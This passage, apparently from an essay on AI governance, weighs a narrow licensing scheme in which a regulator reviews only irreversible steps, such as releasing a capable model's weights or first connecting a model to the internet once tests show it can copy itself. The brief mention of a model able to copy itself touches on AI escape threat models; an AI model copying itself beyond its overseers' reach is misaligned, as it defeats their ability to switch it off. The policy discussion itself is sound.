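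A narrower licence would reduce these drawbacks. A regulator could review only steps that a company can't reverse, such as publishing the weights of a highly capable model, or first connecting a model to the internet after tests show that it can copy itself. Companies could release most hosted models without permission, since they can still switch them off. The regulator would need to examine far fewer models. But someone would still have to decide which models were capable enough to need a licence, and most of the test results would come from the companies themselves.
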